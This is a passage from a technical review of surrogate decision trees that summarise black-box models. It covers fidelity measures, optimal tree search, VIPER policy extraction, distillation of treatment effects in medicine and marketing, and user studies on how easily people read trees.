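One remedy is to report fidelity separately for each leaf. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) presents a tool that does this and shows how many cases each leaf covers. This would only partly help with the knee tree. Suppose 400 of the disagreements fall in the leaf for over-60s with severe cartilage loss, which holds 3,400 patients, and 100 fall in the leaf for younger patients with long-standing pain, which holds 1,100. Those leaves have fidelities of 88% and 91%, and the other two have 100%. The director learns which leaves to distrust, but not which patients, because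 the feature that matters isn't in the tree. To find it, the analysts have to break down the disagreements by features that the tree omits. They could do this without waiting for outcomes, by marking each patient as a match or a mismatch and fitting a second tree to those marks.

A larger tree would also have fewer disagreements to hide. Di Castro and Bertini fitted surrogates of increasing depth to a neural network that classified credit risk:

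| Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 51 | 94.2% |
| 102 | 97.7% |
| 146 | 99.3% |
| 163 | 100% |

The paper doesn't report whether fidelity was measured on held-out cases. A tree with enough leaves can reproduce almost any set of labels on the cases used to fit it, so the figure in the last row may be a poor guide to fidelity on new applicants. Even the smallest of these trees has well over 32 leaves, the size at which users in the diabetes study began to struggle.

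### Searching for a better tree of the same size

Some disagreements result from a poor choice of questions rather than the size limit. If a greedy method has already put age at the top of the knee tree, it has to add the question about blood thinners in two places to correct all 500 patients, which takes six leaves. With a limit of five leaves, it can correct only the 400 older patients, for a fidelity of 99%. A method that searches over whole trees can instead put blood thinners at the top, send everyone who takes them to exercises, and keep the original tree for the rest. That tree also has five leaves and matches the model on every patient.

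Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite comparisons in which the average gap between greedy and optimal trees was 1 to 2 percentage points, and up to 10 on some data sets. These comparisons used trees fitted to outcomes, but the same software can fit a tree to a black box's outputs. Optimal methods typically minimise

share of cases the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves,

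where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 100 of 10,000 patients to be worth adding. A tree can therefore be optimal by this measure and still misdescribe every member of a group of 90.

The fastest exact methods use *branch and bound*. They divide the problem into smaller ones, one for each group of cases that a question creates, and track the best and worst possible score for each. Suppose lower scores are better and trees that start with age can score no better than 0.12. If the search has already found a tree that scores 0.10, it can discard all the trees that start with age. The search still becomes slow with hundreds of features or deep trees.

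Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices hurt a tree's performance much more near the top than near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches all combinations of questions down to a chosen depth, assuming the tree will be greedy below it. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. They report that SPLIT runs over 100 times as fast as fully optimal methods, with a negligible loss of performance.

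Later methods save computation in other ways. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) describes a method that searches for a provably optimal tree using a small set of candidate features, then adjusts the set. The proof covers only the features searched, so a better tree may exist with others. *Literati* (2026) describes an *anytime* method, which aims to find a good tree early and keep improving it, so that an analyst can stop when time runs out.

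Hamsa Bastani and colleagues chose a greedy method over non-greedy ones because they considered it faster and thought that putting the most informative question first resembles human reasoning. They also argued that overfitting, a common reason to avoid greedy trees, matters less when the analyst can generate as many labelled cases as she likes. That is a fair point about accuracy, but greedy trees can still need more leaves for the same fidelity, as in the blood-thinner example. The researchers' user study compared greedy trees with rule lists, not with optimal trees.

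### Trees that imitate a sequence of actions

The knee model makes one recommendation per patient. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to take a series of actions that earns as much total reward as possible. For example, it might move a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. Imitating such a program, the teacher, with a tree is harder because one wrong action can lead to a situation, or *state*, that the teacher never reached, so there are no examples of what the teacher would do there.

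Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER. It starts by running the teacher and recording its action in each state, and fits a tree to the records. It then lets the tree act, looks up what the teacher would have done in every state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the collection and fits a new tree. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, already collected examples in this way. VIPER adds a weight for each state s:

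w(s) = V*(s) − min Q*(s, a).

Here Q*(s, a) is the teacher's expected total future reward after taking action a in state s and then acting as usual, the minimum is over all available actions, and V*(s) is the expected reward if the teacher chooses the action itself. The weight is therefore the largest loss in reward that a single wrong action could cause. When the pole is nearly upright, the right action might lead to 100 more seconds of balance and the wrong one to 99, so the weight is 1. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong action might lead to only 5 seconds instead of 100, so the weight is 95. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to these weights, which makes the tree prioritize accuracy in the dangerous states.

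When there are only two actions and the teacher picks the better one, w(s) equals the stakes |τ(x)| in the formula for lost policy value. It also has the same weakness, because the values are the teacher's own estimates and may be wrong.

An example in the paper shows that plain agreement with the teacher can be a very misleading measure of a policy. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door one step before the left end leads to a prize of, say, 300 points, and the right end has a prize of slightly less. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A policy of always going left matches the teacher everywhere except at the door, so it walks past the prize and earns nothing. A policy of always going right earns nearly 300, but its fidelity is far lower because it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere.

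On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 385 leaves to match the teacher's perfect score of 21 points, while DAgger without the weights needed 3,984. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 64 leaves and DAgger needed 1,730. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees with at most 1,024 leaves to ten teachers, using examples that the teachers generated. The table shows the total reward in several tasks from both papers. Half-cheetah and walker are simulated bodies that must run or walk.

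| Task and method | Leaves | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, VIPER | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Pong, VIPER | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, VIPER | 4,879 | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Cart and pole, Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 500 | 488 |
| Half-cheetah, Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker, Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The two papers used different teachers and versions of the tasks, so their rows aren't directly comparable. Within each paper, though, trees do well on simple tasks. When they have to control many joints at once, they either lose a large part of the reward or need thousands of leaves, and a tree with 4,879 leaves is no easier to read than the network it replaces.

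VIPER was designed mainly to produce trees that software could check, and a few hundred leaves is small for that purpose. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) also uses trees for verification, with about 1,800 leaves per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. It describes the list of features the trees use most often as an interpretable audit trail. A reader can learn from this list that distance to the nearest target matters a lot, but not what the agent does at any given distance.

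The software checks can find failures that average reward misses. In a simplified version of Pong, a VIPER tree with 16 leaves averaged the maximum reward over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then used a theorem prover to check whether the tree could ever lose, and found that it could. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in this case. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, and the prover confirmed that the new tree never loses. They could not prove this for the full game because they had no exact description of how its states change.

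Ringer and Tokic start with a large tree and shrink it. Their method counts how often each part of the tree is used, removes the least used parts, runs the tree again and restores any part whose removal lowers the reward too much. They include the last step because some rarely used parts turn out to be crucial. This check could still miss a rare loss like the one in simplified Pong, since such a loss would barely change the average reward.

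On a simulated moon landing, the unpruned tree with 1,024 leaves earned 90% of the teacher's reward, a pruned tree with 126 leaves earned 62%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. Going from 126 leaves to 32 probably didn't improve the landing that much. Rewards varied by around 90 points or more on either side of each tree's average, and the averages for the two smaller trees were only 43 points apart. An analyst who picks the best of many pruned trees should test it again on new runs before trusting its score.

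The shape of a tree matters as well as its size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions that imitated a heating controller. With enough questions, trees that could grow deeper on one side came closer to the controller's reward than evenly filled trees with the same number of questions.

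Imitation also limits how well a tree can perform. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no small tree can approximate the teacher well, the imitating tree will perform badly, even if another small tree would do well by solving the task differently. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *SPOT* (2025) therefore optimises the reward of a size-limited tree directly, although this problem is generally as hard as tree searches for which no fast algorithm is known. Imitation has been the more popular approach. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 17 works up to 2024 that fit surrogate trees to learned policies and 10 that learn a tree policy directly.

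A VIPER tree that earns full reward can replace its teacher, but if the teacher stays in use, the tree may be a poor guide to its behavior. VIPER gives little weight to states where the choice of action hardly affects reward, so the tree may act quite differently from the teacher in those states.

### Cases unlike the ones used for fitting

The knee tree matches the model on 95% of patients at a hospital where 8% take blood thinners, but on only 81% at a second hospital where 30% do. The analysts can run the tree and the model on the second hospital's records to discover this before any patient is treated.

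They cannot do that for kinds of patients who have not appeared yet. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this problem with small Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They trained the networks to complete sequences of nested brackets, a task with an exact right answer. They then simplified one part of each network, either by reducing its internal vectors to a few dimensions or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. Researchers commonly start with these steps when they try to explain how a network works.

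A network reduced to four dimensions made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often differed from it, so anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated what the network had learned. Another simplification let the network look back at only one earlier bracket at a time. It was faithful on new patterns but slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so it made the network look more capable than it was.

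The same kind of gap appeared in larger networks trained on Java to predict the next character of computer code. These networks agreed less with their simplified versions on other programming languages than on Java. The drop was largest when the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier in the code. For one component, agreement on such names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. Java code with deeper nesting than in training showed no noticeable gap, so unfamiliar data do not always reduce agreement.

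Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to make it, and drops weaker ones that the model needs only in unusual cases. Including unusual cases when fitting the simplification might help, but they expect only a partial solution. They worked with small networks, simplified one component at a time and did not test trees, but their explanation also applies to trees. A greedy method ranks the blood-thinner question low because few patients in the data take blood thinners, and a tree without that question will fail in places where many patients take them.

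### When small changes produce a different tree

Two analysts can follow the same procedure on nearly the same data and show the director different trees. Suppose cartilage loss and walking distance separate the knee model's recommendations almost equally well, with gains of 0.080 and 0.079. A slightly different sample can reverse their order, and because every later question depends on the first, the rest of the tree may change too. Both trees might have a fidelity of 95% but could contradict each other on up to 10% of patients.

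This causes trouble when analysts refit the tree after each model update. If the new tree begins with walking distance instead of cartilage loss, the director can't tell whether the model has changed or only the tree. The analysts can find out by measuring the old tree's fidelity to the new model. If it is still 95%, they don't need to show her a new tree.

Generating more cases makes the choice of question more reliable, and the convergence proof by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues supports this remedy. In the earlier example, the analyst's estimate of the age question's gain, 0.08, has a standard error of about 0.011 with 1,000 cases, so she could not detect a difference of 0.001 between two questions. With a million cases, the standard error falls to about 0.0004. Many models can answer a million queries with little computation. However, the proof assumes that each leaf has a single best question,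 and no number of queries can break an exact tie. More queries also do not prevent changes that come from retraining the black box or refitting the distribution that generates the cases.

Trees that use gradual instead of yes-or-no questions, such as the heat-pump controllers, can be unstable for a different reason. The usual way to train them adjusts all the questions at once, so a change near the top can alter what the lower questions do. Building the tree step by step removed this instability.

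Another approach is to examine many good trees together. Babbar and colleagues use SPLIT to approximate the *Rashomon set*, which contains every tree whose score is within a chosen distance ε of the best possible score. Analysts can then measure how important a feature is across the whole set instead of in one tree. If half of the near-best trees begin with cartilage loss and the other half with walking distance, the director knows not to draw conclusions from which one her tree begins with.

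## Measured losses when treatment rules are summarised

To measure how much patients lose when a treatment rule is summarised, an analyst needs estimates of individual treatment effects. The *T-learner* fits one model to the patients who had the operation and another to the patients who did the exercises, runs both on every patient, and takes the difference between the two predictions. A *causal forest* grows thousands of trees whose splits separate patients with large effects from patients with small ones, compares treated with untreated patients inside each leaf, and averages the results. Both methods assume that treatment was random or that the data include whatever influenced the choice. The estimates are usually much noisier than ordinary predictions, and researchers can't check them for individual patients because they see each patient's outcome under only one treatment. They therefore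 test these methods mostly on data sets with simulated outcomes, where they know the true effects.

Analysts can then produce a small tree or rule in three ways:

- An *effect tree* copies the predicted effects. It minimises the average of (τ̂(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))², where τ̂(xᵢ) is the model's predicted effect for patient i and g(xᵢ) is the single number shown at that patient's leaf.
- A *recommendation tree* copies the recommended treatments. It minimises the share of patients for whom its treatment differs from the one with the best predicted outcome.
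- A *direct rule* copies nothing. Among all rules of a permitted size, the analyst picks the one with the highest policy value, estimated from patients' actual outcomes.

Effect trees and recommendation trees can differ even when they summarise the same model. Suppose each tree can have only one split. A tenth of the knee patients take blood thinners, and the model predicts an effect of −4 points for them. For everyone else it predicts +30 if the pain has lasted more than a year and +10 if it hasn't. Half the patients in each group have had pain that long. Splitting on pain duration reduces the squared error by 81, while splitting on blood thinners reduces it by 52, so the effect tree splits on pain duration. Its two leaves show +26.6 and +8.6, so a director who operates on every group with a positive effect would operate on everyone. The recommendation tree splits on blood thinners and matches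 the model's recommendation for every patient, but it doesn't show that the predicted benefit is three times as large for some patients as for others.

### Trees fitted to predicted effects

Distill-HTE, the method that Wu and colleagues built to explain black boxes at Meta, fits effect trees. If a team tracks several outcomes, such as engagement and loading time, the method uses a weighted sum of their squared errors so that one tree covers every outcome. It chooses the questions on one part of the data and computes the effects at the leaves on another. Using the same data for both would exaggerate the differences between segments, because the method picks questions that make segments look different on that data. It also removes leaves with too few treated or untreated people for a comparison.

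Distill-HTE was tested on the Covid data with simulated outcomes and on a fully synthetic data set. The black-box model was a T-learner built from boosted trees. The table shows the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true effects, scaled so that R2P, an earlier method for finding segments, scores 1.

| Method | Covid data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.58 | 0.21 |
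| Distill-HTE | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| T-learner built from single trees | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| R2P | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the Covid data, the tree had about a third of the black box's error. A copy can be more accurate than the original because each leaf shows an average over many people. If the model's errors for similar people are partly random, many of them cancel out. The averaging also hides real differences between people. On the same data, the variance of effects within Distill-HTE's segments was 11 times that within R2P's.

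Huang, Tang and Kenney (2026), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, also use the black box to remove noise before fitting a tree. Their method, *causal distillation trees*, works with any teacher. It fits a greedy tree to the teacher's predicted effects on one half of the data, then uses the other half to estimate each segment's effect as the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people. Huang and colleagues prove that the method finds the best segments as the data grow, at a speed that depends partly on how fast the teacher's errors shrink. The proof assumes that each relevant question reduces the error more than any irrelevant one, given the questions already asked. Effects that follow a parity rule would break this assumption, and a greedy tree could then miss the right segments however much data there were.

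In simulations with 500 people and ten features, Huang and colleagues made the treatment effect depend on two of the features. In one version, the effect averaged 2 for people above a threshold on both features and was zero for everyone else. Causal trees, which are fitted directly to the outcomes to find differences in effect, often split on irrelevant features. Distilled trees mostly found the right features and thresholds if the teacher was built from trees. A teacher made of smooth curves could not represent a sudden jump in the effect, and the trees distilled from it put the thresholds in the wrong places.

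To choose a teacher without knowing the true effects, they refit each candidate on resampled data and pick the one whose trees group the same people together most consistently. They acknowledge that a teacher making the same mistake every time would also do well on this test.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to 1,056 patients from an HIV trial that compared one drug with a combination of two. Patients were counted as doing well if they avoided AIDS, death and the loss of half their CD4 immune cells. The combination raised the share who did well by 13 percentage points on average. In the distilled tree, only patients with low body weight and a low count of CD8 cells, another type of immune cell, appeared not to benefit. The largest effects, 22 to 23 points, were in patients with high CD8 counts and less previous treatment. The tree makes these differences look more certain than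 they are. A segment with a sixth of the patients in the estimation half has a standard error of about 9 points, so 22 is about one standard error above the average. Huang and colleagues assessed the tree by its stability and clinical plausibility, and did not estimate how patients would fare if doctors followed it.

Rehill (2024), in *Distilling Interpretable Causal Trees from Causal Forests*, compared distilled trees with the 10,000-tree causal forest they were distilled from. The simulated data came from a 2016 competition, and each data set had 4,802 people and 58 features. The distilled trees were limited to a depth of four questions. Rehill grew some of them greedily and built the others with an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of 800 trees and keeps the better of each parent and child.

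On the original data, the evolved trees were slightly more accurate than other single trees but less accurate than the full forest, or even a forest of ten trees. When Rehill added noise and correlated features, the distilled trees beat the full forest in most simulations. An analyst with real data can't easily tell which of these cases applies. Rehill tried R-loss, a standard measure that needs only observed outcomes, and found it too noisy to identify the better method. When a tree and a forest disagree about a patient, the analyst may not know whether the tree has lost information or corrected the forest's mistake.

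### Small rules compared with the black box

Wu and colleagues built several methods for choosing treatments and compared them with existing ones. Distill-Policy fits a recommendation tree that gives each leaf the treatment the model recommends for most people in it, so a leaf split 51% to 49% gets the majority treatment however much the minority would lose. GreedyTreeSearch-HTE accounts for the size of those losses by choosing questions that maximise the average predicted outcome under the tree, but it measures those losses using the model's own predictions.

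A third method, No-HTE, fits a direct rule. Its greedy version adds a question only if the best treatment's average effect, measured from the outcomes, is larger in both new groups than in the original one. If no question qualifies, it gives everyone the treatment with the best average effect.

Wu and colleagues also tested policytree, a software package based on *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* by Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018). It searches every tree of a given depth and is designed for *doubly robust scores*, which combine a model's predictions with the actual outcomes. For a patient who had the operation, the score is

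predicted effect + (actual outcome − predicted outcome) / probability of having the operation.

Suppose the model predicts 70 points with the operation and 65 without it, half of all patients have the operation, and this patient has it and reaches 74. Her score is (70 − 65) + (74 − 70)/0.5 = 13. For a patient who did the exercises, the last term is subtracted and uses the probability of exercises. A single score is very noisy, but the average over many patients is right if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are right. The best tree has the highest total score among the patients it assigns to the operation.

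Wu and colleagues needed 2.5 hours to run an exact search on 100,000 people with 12 features and three treatments. They report that the running time grows with the square of the number of people, so a search on 100 million people would take almost 300 years. Some of Meta's data sets include even more people.

The comparison used *regret*, the outcome lost by not giving every person the best treatment for them. The black box's regret was set to 1 on each data set.

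| Method | Home visits for infants | Synthetic data | Marketing e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment for everyone (best choice) | 0.36 | 46.88 | 1.04 |
| Black box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distill-Policy | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| GreedyTreeSearch-HTE | 0.77 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| policytree | 0.87 | 1.45 | not tested |
| No-HTE, greedy version | 0.36 | 46.88 | 1.05 |

In the home-visit data, most infants benefited from the visits, and giving them to everyone worked better than any attempt to personalise. The black box presumably withheld visits from some infants because of errors in its estimates. Distill-Policy copied its recommendations and had the same regret. No-HTE found no useful split, so it treated everyone.

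On the synthetic data, Distill-Policy's tree removed 99.9% of the regret of giving everyone the same treatment, while the black box it copied removed 98%. The tree's remaining regret was therefore 20 times smaller, but the improvement was only about two percentage points of the original regret. No-HTE again found no segments, which was a serious failure here because people needed different treatments.

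The e-mail data come from a real experiment with 64,000 customers, although Wu and colleagues had to fill in each customer's unobserved outcomes from similar customers. On these data the trees did no better than sending everyone the same e-mail, so they lost all of the black box's gain from personalisation, which was only about 4% of the regret. If a report gave only the regret of the black box and of a tree, the tree would look like a good summary. An analyst should therefore always include the best single treatment in the comparison.

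### Targeting with a limited budget

When a clinic can treat only some of the people who might benefit, the order of the predicted effects matters as well as their sign. Acharva and Yener (2026), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, studied rules that could select at most 70% of people with obesity, high blood glucose or a history of smoking. They used two kinds of forest to estimate treatment effects, fitted single decision trees and random forests to those estimates, and selected people by the fitted models' predictions. A random forest is hard to read, so only the single trees could serve as summaries for a reviewer.

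On held-out people, every student's estimated policy value was within 0.011 of its teacher's. Acharva and Yener also measured the overlap between each student's list of selected people and its teacher's, defined as the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap ranged from 0.738 to 0.937. If both lists use the full budget, an overlap of 0.738 means about 15% of the people on the teacher's list are missing from the student's.

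A budget of 70% makes agreement easy, however, because two lists drawn at random would have an overlap of about 0.54. With a budget of 10%, that overlap would be only about 0.05, and the same ranking errors could do much more damage. For some pairs of teacher and student, even when the student matched its teacher well overall, agreement was less stable near the cut-off, where small errors in the predicted effects change who gets treated.

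The small difference in policy value also doesn't show that the detail in the teacher models was worth preserving. Simple policies based on clusters or a causal tree were competitive with the forests, and the planned comparisons showed no significant differences. The data were observational, since nobody was assigned to become obese or stop being obese, so all these estimates depend on whether Acharva and Yener adjusted for the right influences on people's health.

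### Copying a black box or fitting the rule directly

Zhang (2025) argues in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* that a firm that wants a small rule should fit it to outcomes instead of deriving it from a black box. For example, knee patients might fall into four equally large groups, with a rule limited to one question.

| Group | True effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60, severe cartilage loss | +10 | +10 |
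| Over 60, mild loss | −4 | +5 |
| 60 or under, severe loss | +2 | −3 |
| 60 or under, mild loss | −6 | −6 |

The black-box model recommends the operation to everyone over 60. A tree that splits on age agrees with the model on every patient and gains 1.5 points per patient over operating on nobody. A tree that splits on cartilage loss agrees with the model on only half the patients but gains 3 points per patient. The age tree reproduces the model's two mistakes, and any single-split tree that corrected them would be less faithful to the model.

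The tree copied from the black box is one of the permitted small rules, so it can't have a higher value than the rule an analyst gets by choosing the highest-value permitted rule. Zhang adds that copying finds an equally good rule if the black box does at least as well as every permitted rule for every customer and the copying method weights each disagreement by the profit at stake. Every departure from the black box then costs money, so the closest copy is also the most profitable.

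This guarantee covers the estimated value on the data used for fitting, and it requires a search that finds the best rule. The rule that scores best on those data may have done so partly by chance and may do worse on new people. A black box that has averaged out some of the noise can then be a better guide than the raw outcomes. This may be why Distill-Policy beat policytree on Wu and colleagues' synthetic data, although the two methods also relied on different estimates. Huang and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this explanation, since trees with a good teacher found the right segments more often than trees without one. The risk of fitting to chance is smaller with many people and few permitted rules.

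### What a one-sentence rule cost a retailer

Zhang tested the argument on data from an American retailer of electronics and other durable goods. The retailer's 2003 trial covered 176,961 households, each with a 50% chance of getting a $10 coupon by post. He assumed a profit margin of 45% and a postage cost of 37 cents, so mailing a coupon is profitable if it raises a household's December sales by more than 82 cents. He fitted the rules to 80% of the customers and estimated profits on the rest.

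His rules are sentences that a shop assistant could say aloud, ideally with at most five conditions joined by "and", "or" or "either but not both". Each condition must be easy to understand, such as having spent nothing last November. The firm would follow the sentence itself. He estimated that an exact search for the best sentence with three conditions would take more than three weeks, so he used a greedy search, which adds one condition at a time and takes about a minute. The guarantee in favour of direct fitting therefore did not strictly apply to his experiment.

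The best three-condition sentence he found sends coupons to two kinds of customer:

- those who bought at least two items over the last two Christmas seasons and were not among the bigger spenders in spring;
- those who spent a small amount during the previous year's holiday promotion.

| Rule | Profit per customer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | $3.03 | $0.24 |
| Three-condition sentence, fitted directly | $2.80 | $0.27 |
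| Causal forest | $2.78 | $0.26 |
| Three-condition sentence, copied from the network | $2.59 | not given |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 | $0.23 |

Zhang defines the *cost of explanation* as the difference in profit between the best black box and the best sentence. Here it is 23 cents per customer, or 7.5% of the network's profit. The sentence achieves about 62% of the network's profit gain over sending everyone a coupon.

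The 23-cent loss is an imprecise estimate, smaller than the standard error of either rule's profit, although the errors partly cancel because both rules were tested on the same customers. If customers on whom the two rules disagree spend about as much as the others, the standard error of the difference is about 17 cents, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 60 cents to a gain of about 10. Zhang also chose the network as his benchmark because it had the highest test profit of four black boxes, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A firm using the causal forest would have gained 2 cents by switching to the sentence.

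The network's advantage is also somewhat doubtful. It sends coupons to about 18% of customers. Earning 61 cents more per customer than sending everyone a coupon would require each customer it leaves out to bring in about 74 cents more without one, which is twice the postage. Discounts for people who would have bought anyway could account for part of this, and chance may account for some of the rest.

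On the customers used for fitting, the network's profit exceeded the sentence's by $1.09, almost five times the gap on new customers. Most of the network's apparent advantage was profit that it could not reproduce on new customers. An analyst who uses the fitting data to measure the profit lost by summarising may therefore reject a good summary.

Fidelity would also have been a poor guide. The sentence and the network agreed on 75.9% of customers, but two unrelated rules that each mailed coupons to 18% of them would agree on about 70%. Only about a third of the customers the network would mail would also get a coupon under the sentence. Zhang concludes that the sentence captures similar differences between customers, but less finely. The small overlap suggests instead that the two rules mostly pick different people. The sentence would be nearly useless as a description of the network, although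 the data don't rule out that it is an equally good policy.

The sentence copied from the network earned 21 cents less than the one fitted directly. This is only weak evidence for Zhang's argument because the difference is again within the margin of error. The comparison was also uneven, since he trained the network for copying on only 40% of the data but fitted the direct sentence to 80%. His table lists the copied sentence's cost of explanation as 53 cents, but the profits he reports differ by 44 cents.

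He multiplies the 23 cents by 10 million customers to get a loss of $2.3 million a month, and compares it with an expected fine of $2 million for breaking European rules on explaining automated decisions. He assumes a 10% chance of enforcement. Because the 23 cents is so uncertain and the enforcement rate is a guess, the calculation can't establish whether a real firm would save money by complying.

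### Three cases with different results

In medicine and public policy, some small trees have kept everything a reviewer needed and others have lost too much. Logan, Sparapani and colleagues (2017), in *Decision Making and Uncertainty Quantification for Individualized Treatments Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, studied the treatment that prepares patients for a transplant of blood-forming cells. Their model adds up many small trees and is hard to read as a whole, but the single tree they fitted to its recommendations matched the full rule completely. A complicated model can lead to a simple rule because the recommendation depends only on which treatment has the better predicted outcome.

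A trial for chronic depression compared the drug nefazodone, psychotherapy and a combination of both. A tree fitted to the full rule for these patients dropped one of the treatments, because the full rule gave it to only five patients. The trial had 681 participants, so even if each of those five did 10 points worse on a depression scale, the average loss would be less than 0.1 points per participant. The full rule may also have been wrong about those five, since they are too few to check. But a doctor who read only the tree would conclude that the missing treatment was never the best choice. A short note beside the tree listing that treatment and the five patients would fix this.

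In *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, Rehill and Biddle (2024) used a causal forest to estimate how much people gain from education. They found that making the model simple enough to read raised its error unacceptably.

The education model was harder to replace with a small tree. The transplant and depression trees only had to pick one of a few treatments, so they could ignore variation in the effects that didn't change the choice. Someone who evaluates an education policy wants to know how large the gains are and how they differ between people. A tree with eight leaves can show at most eight different gains, so it loses detail wherever effects vary gradually or depend on many features at once. The tree can still do better than the forest when much of the detail in the forest's estimates is error caused by noise, as happened in Rehill's simulations.

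The depression tree lies between the other two cases. Its loss was real, but it affected only a handful of patients and barely changed the average. The transplant tree's perfect match holds only for the choice of treatment. If doctors wanted to tell each patient how much benefit to expect, a tree of the same size might do as badly as the simplified education model.

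## Experiments on whether people can follow trees and rules of different sizes

A small tree may keep nearly all of a treatment rule's value, but that doesn't help the director if she misreads it. Several teams have tested how well people read small models by showing them a model, asking questions whose answers follow from it, and recording how often they are right, how long they take and how well they think they understand it.

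### Tables, trees and ordered rules

The director's three-question tree could also be written as a table with four rows, where every patient fits exactly one row. Or it could be an ordered list: if the patient is over 60 with severe cartilage loss, operate; otherwise, if the patient is over 60, prescribe exercises; otherwise, if the pain has lasted more than a year, operate; otherwise, prescribe exercises. The third rule doesn't mention age, but it applies only to patients aged 60 or under because the first two rules cover everyone over 60.

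*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared the three formats by testing business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured accuracy, time and confidence, and the results favoured tables in which each case fits exactly one entry.

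Many students in the diabetes study misread ordered lists, and other evidence counts against them too. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, cite a 2016 experiment in which people described parts of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately when each rule stood alone than when the rules formed a chain. An analyst should probably avoid any format in which a line's meaning depends on the lines above it. It is less clear whether a table also works better than a tree for experienced readers, since Huysmans and colleagues tested only beginners.

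### The length of the path and the size of the tree

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues varied the properties of trees one at a time. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as birds and insects, using features such as feathers, fins and the number of legs. The 52 people who finished the survey all worked or studied in computing. They included 26 students and 19 experts with doctorates in data mining.

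| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal from its features | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features would have to change to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find a property that is unusual for a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

In the last task, the reader had to notice unusual properties, such as being flightless for a bird, when the tree might put most birds in one leaf and the flightless ones in another. This required searching the whole tree instead of following one path. Experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%, although both groups made few mistakes when classifying animals.

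Piltaver and colleagues found that the most important property was what they call *question depth*, which earlier work had overlooked. It is the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to reach to answer the question. In the classification task, they made 18 comparisons in which only the question depth changed. Greater depth significantly increased the time in 13 of them and the rated difficulty in 16. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, especially when the answer was near the top of the tree. Someone who classifies a single case can ignore every branch the case doesn't take.

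When people rated whole trees, however, the number of leaves mattered most. Across 11 trees, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating, compared with 0.57 for tree depth.

The best tree therefore depends on how people will use it. Two of the enlarged knee trees match the model on all 10,000 patients. The five-leaf tree starts with the question about blood thinners, so 8% of patients need one question and everyone else needs three, an average of 2.84. The six-leaf tree has that question only before a recommendation to operate, so 4,500 patients need three questions and the other 5,500 need two, an average of 2.45. A surgeon who looks up one patient at a time would probably be faster with the six-leaf tree, while the director, who has to approve the whole rule, would probably find the five-leaf tree easier.

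In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a computer performs to get from an input to the model's output, as a proxy for the reader's work. In a tree, each question takes three operations and the leaf takes two more, so reaching a leaf takes 17 operations after five questions and 32 after ten. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. With trees, people became clearly less accurate as the number of operations rose.

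Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. They base this figure on neural networks and acknowledge that the networks themselves may have caused the difficulty. A tree would reach 100 operations only on a path of about 33 questions, so the figure isn't a useful limit for trees.

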